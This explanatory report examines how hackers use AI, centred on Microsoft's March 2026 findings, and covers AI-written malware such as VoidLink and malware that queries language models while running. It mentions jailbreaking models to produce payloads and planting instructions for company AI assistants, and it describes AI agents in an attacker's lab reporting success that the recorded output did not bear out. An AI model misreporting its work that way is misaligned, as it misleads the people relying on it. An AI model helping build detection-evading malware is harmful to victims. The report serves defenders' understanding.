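# How attackers use AI in malware, infrastructure and breached networks: Microsoft's March 2026 findings

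## What did Microsoft report in March 2026?

Hackers working for governments or for profit have used large language models (LLMs) since at least 2023. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that writes and analyses prose and code on request. Attackers mostly use LLMs for ordinary office tasks, such as translating messages, finding errors in scripts and summarising documents. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this helps threat actors (the security industry's term for people or groups that carry out or prepare cyberattacks), because the companies that run email services, operating systems and AI models hold most of the evidence.

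Microsoft is one of those companies. Its *Threat intelligence* page describes Microsoft Threat Intelligence as a community of security researchers, analysts and threat hunters. They work from telemetry, the activity records that security products and online services send back to their maker. According to Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report*, the company takes in more than 165 trillion security signals a day and employs the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers. The signals give Microsoft a very wide view, but they come from its own products.

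Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. "Sleet" marks North Korean state groups, "Typhoon" Chinese ones, "Blizzard" Russian ones and "Sandstorm" Iranian ones. A group that analysts are still classifying is called "Storm" followed by a four-digit number, until they are confident enough to rename it or merge it with a known group.

On 6 March 2026 Microsoft published *AI as tradecraft: How threat actors operationalize AI*. Tradecraft is an intelligence term for working methods. The report's main finding is that most malicious use of AI "today centers on using language models for producing ...". Attackers use them to draft deceptive emails, translate, summarise stolen data, write or debug malware (malicious software) and set up scripts and servers. Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" for these uses and says that "human operators retain control over objectives, targeting, and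 deployment decisions".

Microsoft is claiming that AI helps groups that could already break into companies do so faster, and helps weaker groups get past technical hurdles that used to stop them. The words "for these uses" limit its statement about human control to the production of text, code and media. Microsoft treats early experiments with more independent systems separately.

All the groups Microsoft names in the report are North Korean, and most of the examples involve two of them. Coral Sleet, formerly Storm-1877, is a financially motivated group that chooses its targets opportunistically. Microsoft had followed it for about three years when its analysts discussed the report in *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. It is Microsoft's main example of a group that builds its malware with AI coding tools. Jasper Sleet, formerly Storm-0287,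 is the name for North Korea's remote IT worker programme. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* describes how thousands of people in the programme take technology jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. They use AI to invent applicants and polish CVs, and some go on to steal data from their employers or extort them.

### The stages of an attack

Microsoft arranges its findings by what it calls the attack lifecycle, the order in which an intrusion usually unfolds. The Contagious Interview campaign, active since at least December 2022, illustrates this order. Microsoft (2026) described the campaign, in which attackers pose as recruiters to reach software developers, on 11 March 2026, five days after the report.

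An attack begins with reconnaissance, the study of possible victims and ways in. In the March report, Microsoft describes North Korean groups using AI to extract the skills, duties and vocabulary of a role from job postings, which can help a fake recruiter create a believable vacancy. Attackers also ask LLMs to explain publicly reported software flaws and compare tools they might use.

The next stage is resource development, in which the attacker prepares attack infrastructure: the domains, websites, servers and accounts used to run an attack. In the recruiting campaign, this includes a code repository disguised as a blockchain game. Microsoft reports that attackers use AI to configure and repair their servers and to generate web addresses that resemble those of real brands.

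Then someone has to let the attacker in. The recruiters in Microsoft's case claim to represent cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies. They hold a technical conversation, set an assignment and follow up, as a real employer would, and the candidate eventually downloads the coding exercise and runs it. Security people call the deception social engineering and its result initial access. Phishing and fabricated identities belong here, and they fill a good part of the March report: fluent emails in many languages, forged identity photographs, cloned voices. In a follow-up written during the RSAC security conference that spring, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), the company put the click-through rate of phishing campaigns that use AI at 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional ones. (Microsoft calls this a 450% increase. It is 4.5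 times the rate, or an increase of 350%.)

The coding exercise contains a payload, the part of the malware that does the attacker's work on the victim's machine. This payload is a backdoor, a program that gives the attacker lasting access. OtterCookie, the backdoor Microsoft sees most often in this campaign, first appeared in September 2024 as a basic tool for running remote commands and searching for cryptocurrency keys. Its makers have since turned it into a modular program that steals many kinds of data. It receives instructions through command and control (C2), the servers and channels attackers use to direct compromised machines. The March report discusses writing malware after a section on staying undetected. Much of that earlier section concerns Jasper Sleet's workers, who use AI to answer colleagues' emails in good English and keep up with the job.

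Whatever the attacker does after gaining access is post-compromise activity. Microsoft divides it into seven parts, and the terms are standard in the field:

- discovery, or finding out what the network contains;
- lateral movement, going from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation;
- persistence, keeping access over time;
- privilege escalation, gaining more powerful permissions;
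- collection of valuable data;
- exfiltration, getting that data out;
- impact, which covers extortion and other ways of profiting from the breach.

The recruiting campaign uses several backdoors. They search the developer's computer for password stores, wallet recovery phrases, cryptographic keys and source code, record keystrokes, screenshots and clipboard contents, and send what they collect to the attackers' servers. The attackers then often install another backdoor, Invisible Ferret, for longer-term control. A developer's computer is also a good starting point for attacking the company, because its owner can usually reach the company's source code, its build systems and the servers that run its products.

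Attackers can carry out every step in this chain without AI, but Microsoft argues that AI makes one step after another take less effort. For the steps after a compromise, it compares AI to an "on‑demand research assistant" that helps an intruder understand an unfamiliar network.

### Accelerator and weapon

At the start of the report, Microsoft promises to distinguish AI used as an accelerator from AI used as a weapon, but it never defines either term. It comes closest when discussing the everyday use of AI to keep an operation going, such as for a fake employee's correspondence. Microsoft says AI is used there for efficiency and scale, "not directly to execute attacks".

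That remark gives a workable distinction between AI as an accelerator and AI as a weapon. AI is an accelerator when a person uses it to prepare or speed up a step and then carries out the step, as when an intruder asks a chatbot why a script fails. AI is a weapon when a model performs part of the attack. Malware that queries a model while it runs and changes its behaviour according to the reply would count, as would an agent operating on a victim's network. An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results without a human prompt each time.

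By that test, nearly everything Microsoft documented in March was acceleration. Microsoft called malware with a built-in link to a model "experimental and uneven". It had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, which it attributed mainly to unreliability and operational constraints.

Microsoft's own wording makes this distinction less clear. The heading of its malware section uses the word "weaponization", while the text below describes AI as a "development accelerator". Coral Sleet is also hard to classify. Microsoft reports that the group used agentic tools in a workflow that included creating fake company websites, setting up servers, and testing and deploying payloads. Much of that work no longer needs a person at each step, even if people still choose the victims.

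Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to refuse. It can fall on either side of the distinction, and Microsoft discusses it before the first stage of the lifecycle because attackers may use it at any point. Often they don't need to, because a request for a cover letter or a translation breaks no rule and the model cannot detect that the applicant does not exist.

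The report also covers attacks on AI systems, such as planting instructions in material that a company's AI assistant will read. It ends with advice for defenders, much of it tied to Microsoft's products. Against phishing, Microsoft recommends relying more on behavioural detection, which identifies an attack by what it does, and less on static indicators, such as file fingerprints or domains that defenders can put on a blocklist.

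### The 2024 baseline

Microsoft had studied the same question two years earlier with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its analysts shared activity from infrastructure they already attributed to known groups, so that OpenAI could check for misuse of its models. Both companies published the results on 14 February 2024. Microsoft was then tracking more than 300 threat actors and profiled a sample of five, all linked to states. The uses below are drawn from Microsoft's account and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

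| Group | State | What it used LLMs for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Research on satellite communications and radar; basic scripting |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts and think tanks; drafting phishing messages; understanding published software flaws; basic scripting |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Phishing messages; app and web code; research on how malware avoids detection |
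| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts and debugging; phishing content; commands for deeper access to a system |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and prominent people; fixing code; research on hiding processes |

Microsoft and OpenAI closed the accounts they had identified. Microsoft concluded that attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool", and reported that neither company had yet seen "particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques". They had also found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored. OpenAI said that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI already offered.

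Most of the March 2026 categories were already on this 2024 list. It included research, scripting, debugging, translation and phishing, as well as Charcoal Typhoon's work on commands for use after a break-in. In 2026, Microsoft also reused a 2024 example of attackers studying software flaws with AI, in which Emerald Sleet asked about a flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool.

Microsoft wrote in 2024 that groups were "exploring and testing" AI, but its 2026 report describes groups that have built it into their routines. Coral Sleet, for example, uses AI from the first lure to the finished payload. Safeguards also look weaker in the later report. In the 2024 findings, a model declined when Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that might serve a malicious purpose, but Coral Sleet has created new payloads by jailbreaking AI models. The 2026 report also describes early signs of attackers using AI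 agents, which the 2024 findings did not mention.

Microsoft does not claim that attackers have gained new kinds of attack. It says AI speeds up existing post-compromise practice "rather than introducing fundamentally new behaviors", and its conference follow-up repeats that objectives are the same while tempo, iteration and scale have changed. The 2024 finding on novelty therefore largely stands. The claim of deeper use is harder to check because Microsoft does not say how many groups or attacks it saw using AI.

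On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, a Microsoft analyst who follows Coral Sleet said the group had been fairly consistent for years but had sped up sharply in the previous six months or less. It would try a new form of attack on real targets, drop it if it failed and expand it if it worked. His colleague Greg Schlomer suggested that Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet had moved first because of how North Korea's groups are organized. Jasper Sleet's thousands of operators work in loosely connected cells that pick their own tools, whereas the country's intelligence-focused hacking units are more bureaucratic and probably have less freedom to experiment.

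Schlomer called the use of AI "pretty far beyond an experiment". Asked whether North Korean operations looked materially different from two years before, he said it was "still pretty early" but that he expected to answer "absolutely" in six months. Microsoft followed up on 29 October 2026 in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026). It placed both groups at the top of a four-stage scale of AI adoption but still judged that people were directing the operations, according to the summary in IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). The March judgement on agents became outdated sooner, as a criminal group, Storm-3358, began to target financial firms with an agentic attack framework that same October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

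## How do attackers use AI to write malware?

Malware developers work much as other programmers do. They write a first version, test it and fix what breaks. They also adapt it to other machines, since a backdoor built for Windows may fail on a Mac, and rewrite it once security products can detect it. A group that relies on malware for its income therefore spends a good deal of its time on maintenance.

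Microsoft reports that AI helps attackers throughout this cycle. They use AI coding tools to draft components, find errors, and adapt working code to new environments. They also have the tools reproduce the same function in another programming language or with different libraries (ready-made code that programmers build on). Microsoft's only example of attackers using AI for testing is Coral Sleet's agentic workflow.

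This saves attackers time and reduces the skill they need. Microsoft says they can renew their tools more often "without requiring deep expertise across every stage". Someone who knows JavaScript but not Go can now produce a Go version of a backdoor without learning the language or finding a colleague who knows it. In all these cases, attackers use the model only before the malware reaches a victim, whereas a rarer kind of malware queries a model while it runs.

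### Why rewriting matters

A password stealer rewritten in another programming language can do exactly what the original did, but security products may not recognise it. Many of them rely on static indicators such as file fingerprints, and changing a single character gives a file a new fingerprint. Products also look for fragments of code that survive small edits, but a version in another language may share hardly any of those with the original.

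Each new version therefore means work for both the attacker, who has to write it, and the defender, who has to find it, analyse it and update the blocklist. AI greatly reduces the attacker's share of that work. IBM's X-Force researchers call this "a numbers game" in *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*. They expect more "ephemeral malware", which attackers might use once before building a new version. They don't yet expect AI to make malware noticeably more sophisticated, but they warn defenders against taking comfort in that, because attackers have often succeeded with simple tools.

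In its 11 March post on the fake job interviews, Microsoft described two versions of the campaign's OtterCookie backdoor in active use. The newer one, which Microsoft's analysts had tracked since October 2025, did the same things as the older one but disguised its text and logic much more heavily, making the file substantially harder to analyse or match against known signatures. Microsoft didn't say whether AI did the rewriting. It also described FlexibleFerret, a less common backdoor from the same campaign, which exists in both Go and Python.

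Both versions of OtterCookie still have to search the disk for valuable files and send them somewhere, so behavioural detection can catch a version no one has seen before. Easy rewriting helps attackers most against defences that rely on recognising a particular file.

Faster development also means attackers lose less work when a tool fails. A group that can build a tool in an afternoon instead of a month will be more willing to test it on real targets and drop it if it fails, as Coral Sleet does.

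### Coral Sleet and OtterCookie

OtterCookie is malware used to steal, mostly from software developers. Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, examined closely related malware after the attackers posted a fake job with a "coding challenge" attached in Elastic's community chat.

According to The Record's *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users*, Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel traced thefts of up to $12 million in the first three months of 2026 to one group using OtterCookie and related malware. The group drew on 26,584 wallets held on 2,726 infected systems, which works out at no more than about $4,400 a machine. With so little taken from each machine, the business depends on volume, so a tool that helps its operators produce more lures and more versions of their malware directly increases revenue.

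Expel calls this group HexagonalRodent. In Expel's *Inside Lazarus*, Hutchins reports that it makes heavy use of generative AI, including ChatGPT and Cursor, a code editor built around AI. The malware alone doesn't show whether HexagonalRodent and Coral Sleet are the same people. Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* explains that several distinct North Korean clusters share OtterCookie and its companion programs. Expel coined a new name partly because security companies publish too little about the groups they track for outsiders to match them. Still, Expel's finding that people who deploy OtterCookie rely on AI coding tools makes Microsoft's account of Coral Sleet more believable, because it comes from a different company.

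Microsoft says that Coral Sleet has jailbroken models to make new payloads. It also says the group has used AI coding tools to generate, refine and reimplement parts of its malware, and that the group's abilities grew quickly as a result. Microsoft's analysts found OtterCookie samples with marks typical of AI-written code, such as chatty comments. Readers can see these marks in the published snippets but cannot check the other claims, and Microsoft does not explain how it observed the coding tools in use.

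Five days later, Microsoft was less sure that such marks pointed to AI. In its post on fake interviews, it described similar features in FlexibleFerret and another recent backdoor from the campaign. It wrote that they "may indicate the use of development acceleration tools" but mainly reflected the attackers' changing habits and haste. In a caption in the same post, however, Microsoft called some of that code "AI-assisted" without qualification.

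The evidence of a change at Coral Sleet comes more from its pace. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, an analyst introduced only as Vlad said the group had accelerated over the previous six months. Both the volume and the variety of its activity had risen, he said, and it was trying things his team had never seen it do. He compared its way of working to a startup's, with small teams free to experiment. He attributed the acceleration to AI, which he said the group now used at the core of every step.

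Six months before the podcast was September 2025. Microsoft dates the more heavily disguised version of OtterCookie to October 2025, along with the earliest activity it reports for the other new backdoor. These dates fit Vlad's account, although Microsoft does not draw the connection. A group can also speed up because it hires more people or has more money. Vlad's explanation is the informed judgement of someone who has watched the group for years, but it would be stronger with counts of samples or attacks before and after the change, which he did not give.

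Microsoft examined Coral Sleet again in its October 2026 study of North Korean groups. According to IntelFusions, the study found that the group had been running a workflow since April to trojanise private GitHub repositories. GitHub is a site where programmers store and collaborate on code, and a private repository is visible only to people with permission. Trojanising software means hiding malicious code in a program that looks legitimate. Microsoft judged it highly likely that the group had built this capability with an AI development platform.

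This is a broader use of AI than in the OtterCookie samples, which were single pieces of malware that a model had helped to write. The group can reuse a workflow, so here AI probably helped to build the process that produces infected software. If the repositories belong to victims, the danger spreads beyond the developer whose account the attackers entered, because colleagues trust shared code and may build it into products. IntelFusions does not say whose repositories they are or how many the group has altered. The words "highly likely" also leave some possibility that a human programmer wrote the tool.

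IntelFusions reports that Microsoft named Cursor among the tools that had likely helped several other North Korean groups generate, debug and disguise code. According to Microsoft, the North Korean group Sapphire Sleet likely used AI in an August 2026 compromise of software written in Rust, and the malware was markedly better than the group's earlier work. In March, Vlad's colleague Greg Schlomer had predicted that AI would narrow the gap between the country's weaker and stronger groups, with the weaker ones starting to produce more advanced malware. Sapphire Sleet's improvement is only one case, and its link to AI is likely but not certain.

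### Who is the author?

Microsoft's descriptions of AI's role in malware seem to contradict each other. The March report says AI works within "human-guided malware workflows, with end-to-end authoring remaining operator-driven". On the podcast five days later, host Sherrod DeGrippo asked whether the analysts were seeing malware written by AI from beginning to end. Vlad answered, "One hundred percent," and said "absolutely" when DeGrippo checked that he meant real attacks and not research.

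Vlad used "one hundred percent" to mean that such malware certainly exists, and he didn't say how much of it there is. The report says that AI "typically" works in the way it describes, which leaves room for exceptions. These two qualifications remove part of the conflict.

Most of the rest comes from the word "authoring". When a program is written by hand, the person who decides what it should do usually also writes the code. AI coding tools separate these jobs. A person can describe the program, supply some starting material, review the results and decide where to use them without writing any code. AI writes such a program and a person directs it, so both descriptions can be true. Vlad seems to have had something like this in mind. Later in the same conversation, he said that an attacker is "just driving the AI and it chooses how to structure it".

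The report and Vlad's account differ on how much the attacker contributes. The report describes a programmer with a capable assistant that saves effort on dealing with errors and rewriting code. Vlad described a model that takes a target, explores several ways to reach it, writes a script and gets there with little supervision. He said this change had happened in the previous three months and thought attackers no longer needed to know even the basics of how malware is built. The accounts may differ simply because the report summarises older cases. Neither the report nor the podcast identifies a specific piece of malware that AI wrote from start to finish, so Microsoft's material cannot show how much the operator did. Cases in which investigators saw the development process provide better evidence.

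### VoidLink

The clearest of these is VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux systems with special functions for cloud services. Researchers at the security company Check Point first took it for the work of a well-funded team, because it was mature, efficient and growing quickly. They changed their minds when they found that the developer had left a folder on a server open to anyone. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January, reports that the folder held source code, design documents, test reports and helper files that an AI coding assistant called TRAE SOLO had saved automatically. The helper files preserved key parts of the developer's original instructions to the assistant.

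The developer began by asking the AI for a plan, based on notes about the design and probably on a small body of existing code. The AI produced one for three separate teams, with schedules, coding rules and criteria for accepting each piece of work. The earliest planning document, dated 27 November 2025, sets out 20 weeks of development. A test report from 4 December, a week later, shows a working framework of more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point concluded that the teams had not existed and that one person had probably directed an AI through the whole plan.

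The planning documents read like LLM output, and the finished code follows their rules so closely that Check Point saw little room for doubt that the developer had used them as instructions. When its researchers gave the documents to a model in the same programming environment, the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. Because that experiment started from a finished specification, it doesn't show how much knowledge the developer needed to get a good plan.

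Check Point concluded that AI wrote VoidLink "almost entirely", "likely under the direction of a single individual". In the workflow its researchers describe, the model does nearly all the coding, while the developer tests and integrates the code and refines the specification. They compare the developer to a product owner, the person on a software team who decides what gets built. Microsoft's phrase "operator-driven" fits this case well enough if it means that the operator directed the project, not that they did the programming.

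The case gives less support to Vlad's claim that attackers no longer need to understand malware. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* credits the developer with deep security knowledge and a disciplined way of working. Most of the activity Check Point sees on criminal forums comes from people without that discipline, and their results are unsophisticated. An expert with AI did the work of a team in a week, but that doesn't mean a beginner could have done it. VoidLink also came to light only because its developer was careless, and Check Point notes that more capable users of AI leave far fewer traces on the forums, so nobody knows how many similar projects exist.

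### The framework Sophos found

The security company Sophos also saw a machine that an attacker was using to develop tools. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes how the machine appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts from a folder of test files. The attacker was building a framework of tools for use after a break-in and testing them against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch computers for suspicious activity. These included products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

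The evidence of AI use is again direct. Sophos recovered scripts that AI had partly written, a code repository, and the instructions that assigned roles to a group of AI agents. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model, managed core operations and set rules for the others. Another ran the tests, and the rest did supporting work such as writing documentation and setting up machines. The agents were also instructed to read published security research and turn it into techniques to try.

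Sophos found that AI played a "more limited" part in developing the malware itself, although this setup looks more autonomous than VoidLink because agents gave rules to other agents. The AI mainly coordinated the work and supported experiments, while a human reviewed the results and decided on the next round. One component that mapped a victim's network chose from a fixed list of actions, as ordinary automated software does, even though it looked like an AI making decisions.

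The attacker's system produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. The agents first reported that most attempts had failed and then, after several rounds, that almost all of them worked. Sophos found that the recorded output did not necessarily support this claim and could not explain the difference. An attacker who believed the agents might have gone into a real network with tools that didn't work, so a human reviewer with some understanding of what the tools were meant to do had to check the results.

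Sophos links the framework to known ransomware and data theft operations. Rafe Pilling, the company's director of threat intelligence, would not name the group, but in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) he said it was active and affecting organisations worldwide, including in the United States.

### Slopoly

IBM had much less evidence. In early 2026, its X-Force team found an unfamiliar script on an infected server while investigating a ransomware attack by a criminal group it calls Hive0163. The script, which the team named Slopoly, was a simple backdoor that reported to the attackers' server and carried out commands. IBM did not recover the program that had probably generated Slopoly, or any of the commands the attackers sent through the backdoor.

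The researchers inferred the use of AI from the script alone. It had extensive comments, careful logging, clearly named variables and an unused function, possibly left over from an earlier round of work with a model. The comments also called the script "polymorphic", which means that malware changes its own code, but this script could not do that. These signs make AI authorship likely, but they don't show which model wrote the script, how long the work took or how much a person corrected. IBM's remark that AI lets criminals develop such frameworks in a fraction of the time it used to take is plausible, but there are no measurements from this attack to support it.

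Human direction is easier to see in how the attackers used Slopoly, because someone chose to test it where a failure would do little harm. Hive0163 already had several backdoors of its own and used them in the same attack. It deployed Slopoly only at a late stage, and IBM interpreted this as a trial under real conditions.

IBM rated the script "mediocre at best" and thought the model behind it was probably not one of the more advanced models. One of its researchers told the trade publication IT Brew that the mediocrity was "likely temporary" (*AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says*, 2026). VoidLink supports that view, since an expert with a better method had built this far more advanced malware before IBM published its findings. But Hive0163 had little need of anything better, because Slopoly kept the group's access to the server open for more than a week.

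## Does malware call on AI while it runs?

A few known malware programs use an AI model to write part of their code during the attack. VoidLink and Slopoly, by contrast, needed no model once they were finished.

Such malware carries a prompt (a written request) and sends it to an LLM while running on the victim's machine. The model replies with commands or code, which the malware then runs. The malware usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another. Commercial AI services generally require an API key, a long password tied to a customer's account, so the malware normally has to carry a key as well.

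### What an attacker gains and pays

Ordinary malware can do only what its developer planned for, unless an operator sends it new instructions. Malware that can query a model could describe the machine it has infected and get back commands suited to it. It could also be harder to recognise, because if the commands that steal files arrive only after infection, a scanner that inspects the program beforehand can't detect them, and the model may write them differently next time. In March, Microsoft mentioned both the ability to adapt to surroundings and the reduction in static indicators for defenders.

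It also listed three limits: latency, reliability and operational risk. Latency is the delay while each request travels to the AI service and the model writes an answer. This hardly matters for a program that makes one request and then copies documents, but the delays add up if every step needs a new answer. Reliability is probably the bigger problem. Models sometimes write code that doesn't work, misread a request or refuse it. A developer who gets a broken script from a chatbot can see the error and ask again, but malware on a victim's machine runs without anyone there to do that, and a failed command may trigger a security alert.

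Much of the operational risk for attackers comes from relying on someone else's AI service. The provider can close the attacker's account, which disables every copy of the malware that uses its key. A company that blocks AI services on its network also cuts the malware off. Attackers can avoid this by running an openly available model themselves, but capable models are large. According to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*, the PromptLock program used OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b, which takes up more than ten gigabytes. Malware is easy to notice if it downloads that much onto an office computer and then slows the computer down. An attacker can keep the model on a separate server instead, but defenders can block that server too.

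Microsoft based its judgement that such malware was "experimental and uneven" on public reporting by others. It described no sightings of its own and named no malware, whereas its account of Coral Sleet drew on its own observations. The reliability of the judgement therefore depends on the published cases.

### The documented families

Several of those cases appear in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, had already described one of them in July in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), and the security company ESET (2025) had announced another in August. The tracker's February edition (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) added HONESTCUE.

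| Malware | Reported by | Purpose | Used on real targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, also called PROMPTSTEAL | CERT-UA, July 2025; Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Stealing documents and system details | Yes, in Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Stealing developers' credentials | Yes |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Installing itself and rewriting its own code | No, still in development |
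| HONESTCUE | Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Downloading and starting other malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PromptLock | ESET, August 2025 | Stealing or encrypting files | No, a university prototype |

LAMEHUG has two names because CERT-UA and Google named the same malware separately. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists PROMPTSTEAL as another name for it. Treating the names as two cases would count the best evidence for this kind of malware twice.

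CERT-UA published its findings on 17 July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. The attackers emailed Ukrainian executive bodies from a compromised account, posing as a ministry representative. The attached program gathered details of the computer, searched the user's folders for Office documents, PDFs and text files, and sent them out. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28 (Microsoft's name for it is Forest Blizzard), a group controlled by Russia's special services. The malware got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Google Threat Intelligence Group had never before seen malware query an LLM in a live operation. It thought the malware probably used stolen access tokens to reach the model.

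The model did little in this attack. Fixed prompts asked it for routine commands that a competent administrator could write in a few minutes, and the malware ran the reply without checking it. Getting the commands from the model kept them out of the malware file, but LAMEHUG hardly adapted to anything, because the model never chose a target or a next step. Still, a state group had used it against a government about eight months before Microsoft's report. Google also found newer samples with better disguise and a different way of communicating with the attackers, so APT28 evidently thought the malware worth developing.

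QUIETVAULT steals the tokens that developers use to access GitHub and NPM, a registry of JavaScript code. It then uses AI tools already installed on the infected machine to look for other secrets. So the attacker needs no AI account or large download, and traffic from a developer's computer to an AI service looks normal. The method works only on machines with such tools, but many developers now have them.

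PROMPTFLUX was more ambitious, but it was unfinished when Google found it. It was designed to have Gemini, Google's own model, rewrite its code so that antivirus products would not recognize it. One variant was meant to do this every hour. In the version Google described, the developer had switched off the self-rewriting function, and the malware could not compromise a device or a network. Google could not identify who made it, though the file names resembled lures used by financially motivated criminals. Each new version would also have to preserve the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite, so a single bad answer from the model could break every later copy.

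HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, prompts Gemini for code that downloads and starts another piece of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea. A model's safeguards can be weak against this design because the request looks harmless. Plenty of legitimate software downloads a file and opens it, and the model has no information about the program sending the request.

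PromptLock, which caused the most alarm, was a research prototype rather than an attack. ESET announced it on 27 August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. It used a model to write its scripts as it ran and to decide whether to steal or encrypt data. Two days later, ESET learned that it was New York University research, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues had built it, under the name Ransomware 3.0, to show that an LLM could carry out a complete attack.

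iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains the confusion. The team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files with many security products, without clearly marking it as academic work. ESET had called PromptLock a proof of concept from the start but did not know whose it was. The program does not work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

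### Evidence since March 2026

Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises an examination of two more samples that March by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One was a data stealer whose connection to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't work, which the summary calls "AI theater". The other asked a model whether the machine looked safe before installing its payload. Both samples fit the description "experimental and uneven".

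Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes 405 samples with some connection to AI. The researchers looked for these samples on their customers' computers and found 12. The rest were mainly research code, files that companies had used to test their defences, and ordinary malware that borrowed the name of an AI product. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware probably written with the help of AI, and Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as querying a model.

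That count is weaker evidence about 2026 than its date suggests. The data from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending before CERT-UA disclosed LAMEHUG and more than a year before Unit 42 published. Unit 42 also concluded that AI changes how malicious code is written, not how it runs. This fits the 12 samples, but LAMEHUG received its commands from a model while running.

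The most striking new case from the second half of the year is CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, described it on 22 September for Cisco Talos, the technology company's threat research group. The program asks up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to choose the next action from a limited set and carries out the one with the most votes, whereas LAMEHUG's models only wrote commands for a fixed task. CLOSEDQUORUM needs no operator to send commands and no C2 server of the attacker's own.

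With voting, other models can outvote one bad answer, and the program can keep operating when it loses one of its services, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Voting also adds delay, because the program queries the models one after another, and the attacker has to obtain more keys and keep them working.

Fetterman argues that such malware does more than speed up an attacker, because it can complete a whole phase of an attack unattended. That would be a real change if the models chose well, but Talos could not observe a full run. The public version contained placeholder keys, and Talos could not confirm that anyone had used the malware in an attack. Talos connected the developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards, so CLOSEDQUORUM is unlikely to be another university prototype.

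Microsoft's March judgement still describes most of this malware fairly well. "Experimental" fits PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and CLOSEDQUORUM but understates the use of LAMEHUG and QUIETVAULT, which attackers were already using when Microsoft wrote. Attackers' other uses of AI have advanced faster. In May, another edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models in attackers' work generally, most of which needs no model inside the malware.

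### What the design gives away

Malware that calls a model hides its commands but leaves other traces. Talos released a toolkit for finding them on the same day as its CLOSEDQUORUM analysis. The toolkit searches for traces that include embedded prompts, API keys, the addresses of AI services and signs of software for running a model locally (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). It works from stored descriptions of files, so analysts can sort large numbers of samples without downloading or running them.

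An AI service's address proves little by itself, because much legitimate software contains one. CAIRN therefore looks next for combinations that suggest malicious use before trying to match a known malware family. Prompts are more revealing, because they may state in plain language a purpose that analysts usually have to work out from code. Attackers can disguise that text, however. LAMEHUG, for example, can encode its queries, according to MITRE ATT&CK. A prompt also doesn't prove that the malware calls a model. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 survey, the prompts in FRUITSHELL, a remote-access program, are meant to mislead security products that use AI.

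A provider can trace an API key to an account. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and used what it had learned to make Gemini better at refusing such requests. Disabling an account works less well when the key is stolen, because the account belongs to another victim and the attacker can look for a new key. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that criminals harvest keys from poorly secured AI tools and resell them. By November, the group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) had described victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands.

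Defenders can also check network traffic. An accounting server that suddenly contacts an AI service is worth investigating, because malware could be querying a model or only using the service to relay messages. Such traffic is much weaker evidence on a developer's computer, where QUIETVAULT operates, and in any company whose staff use AI all day. Defenders there have to know which programs normally contact these services.

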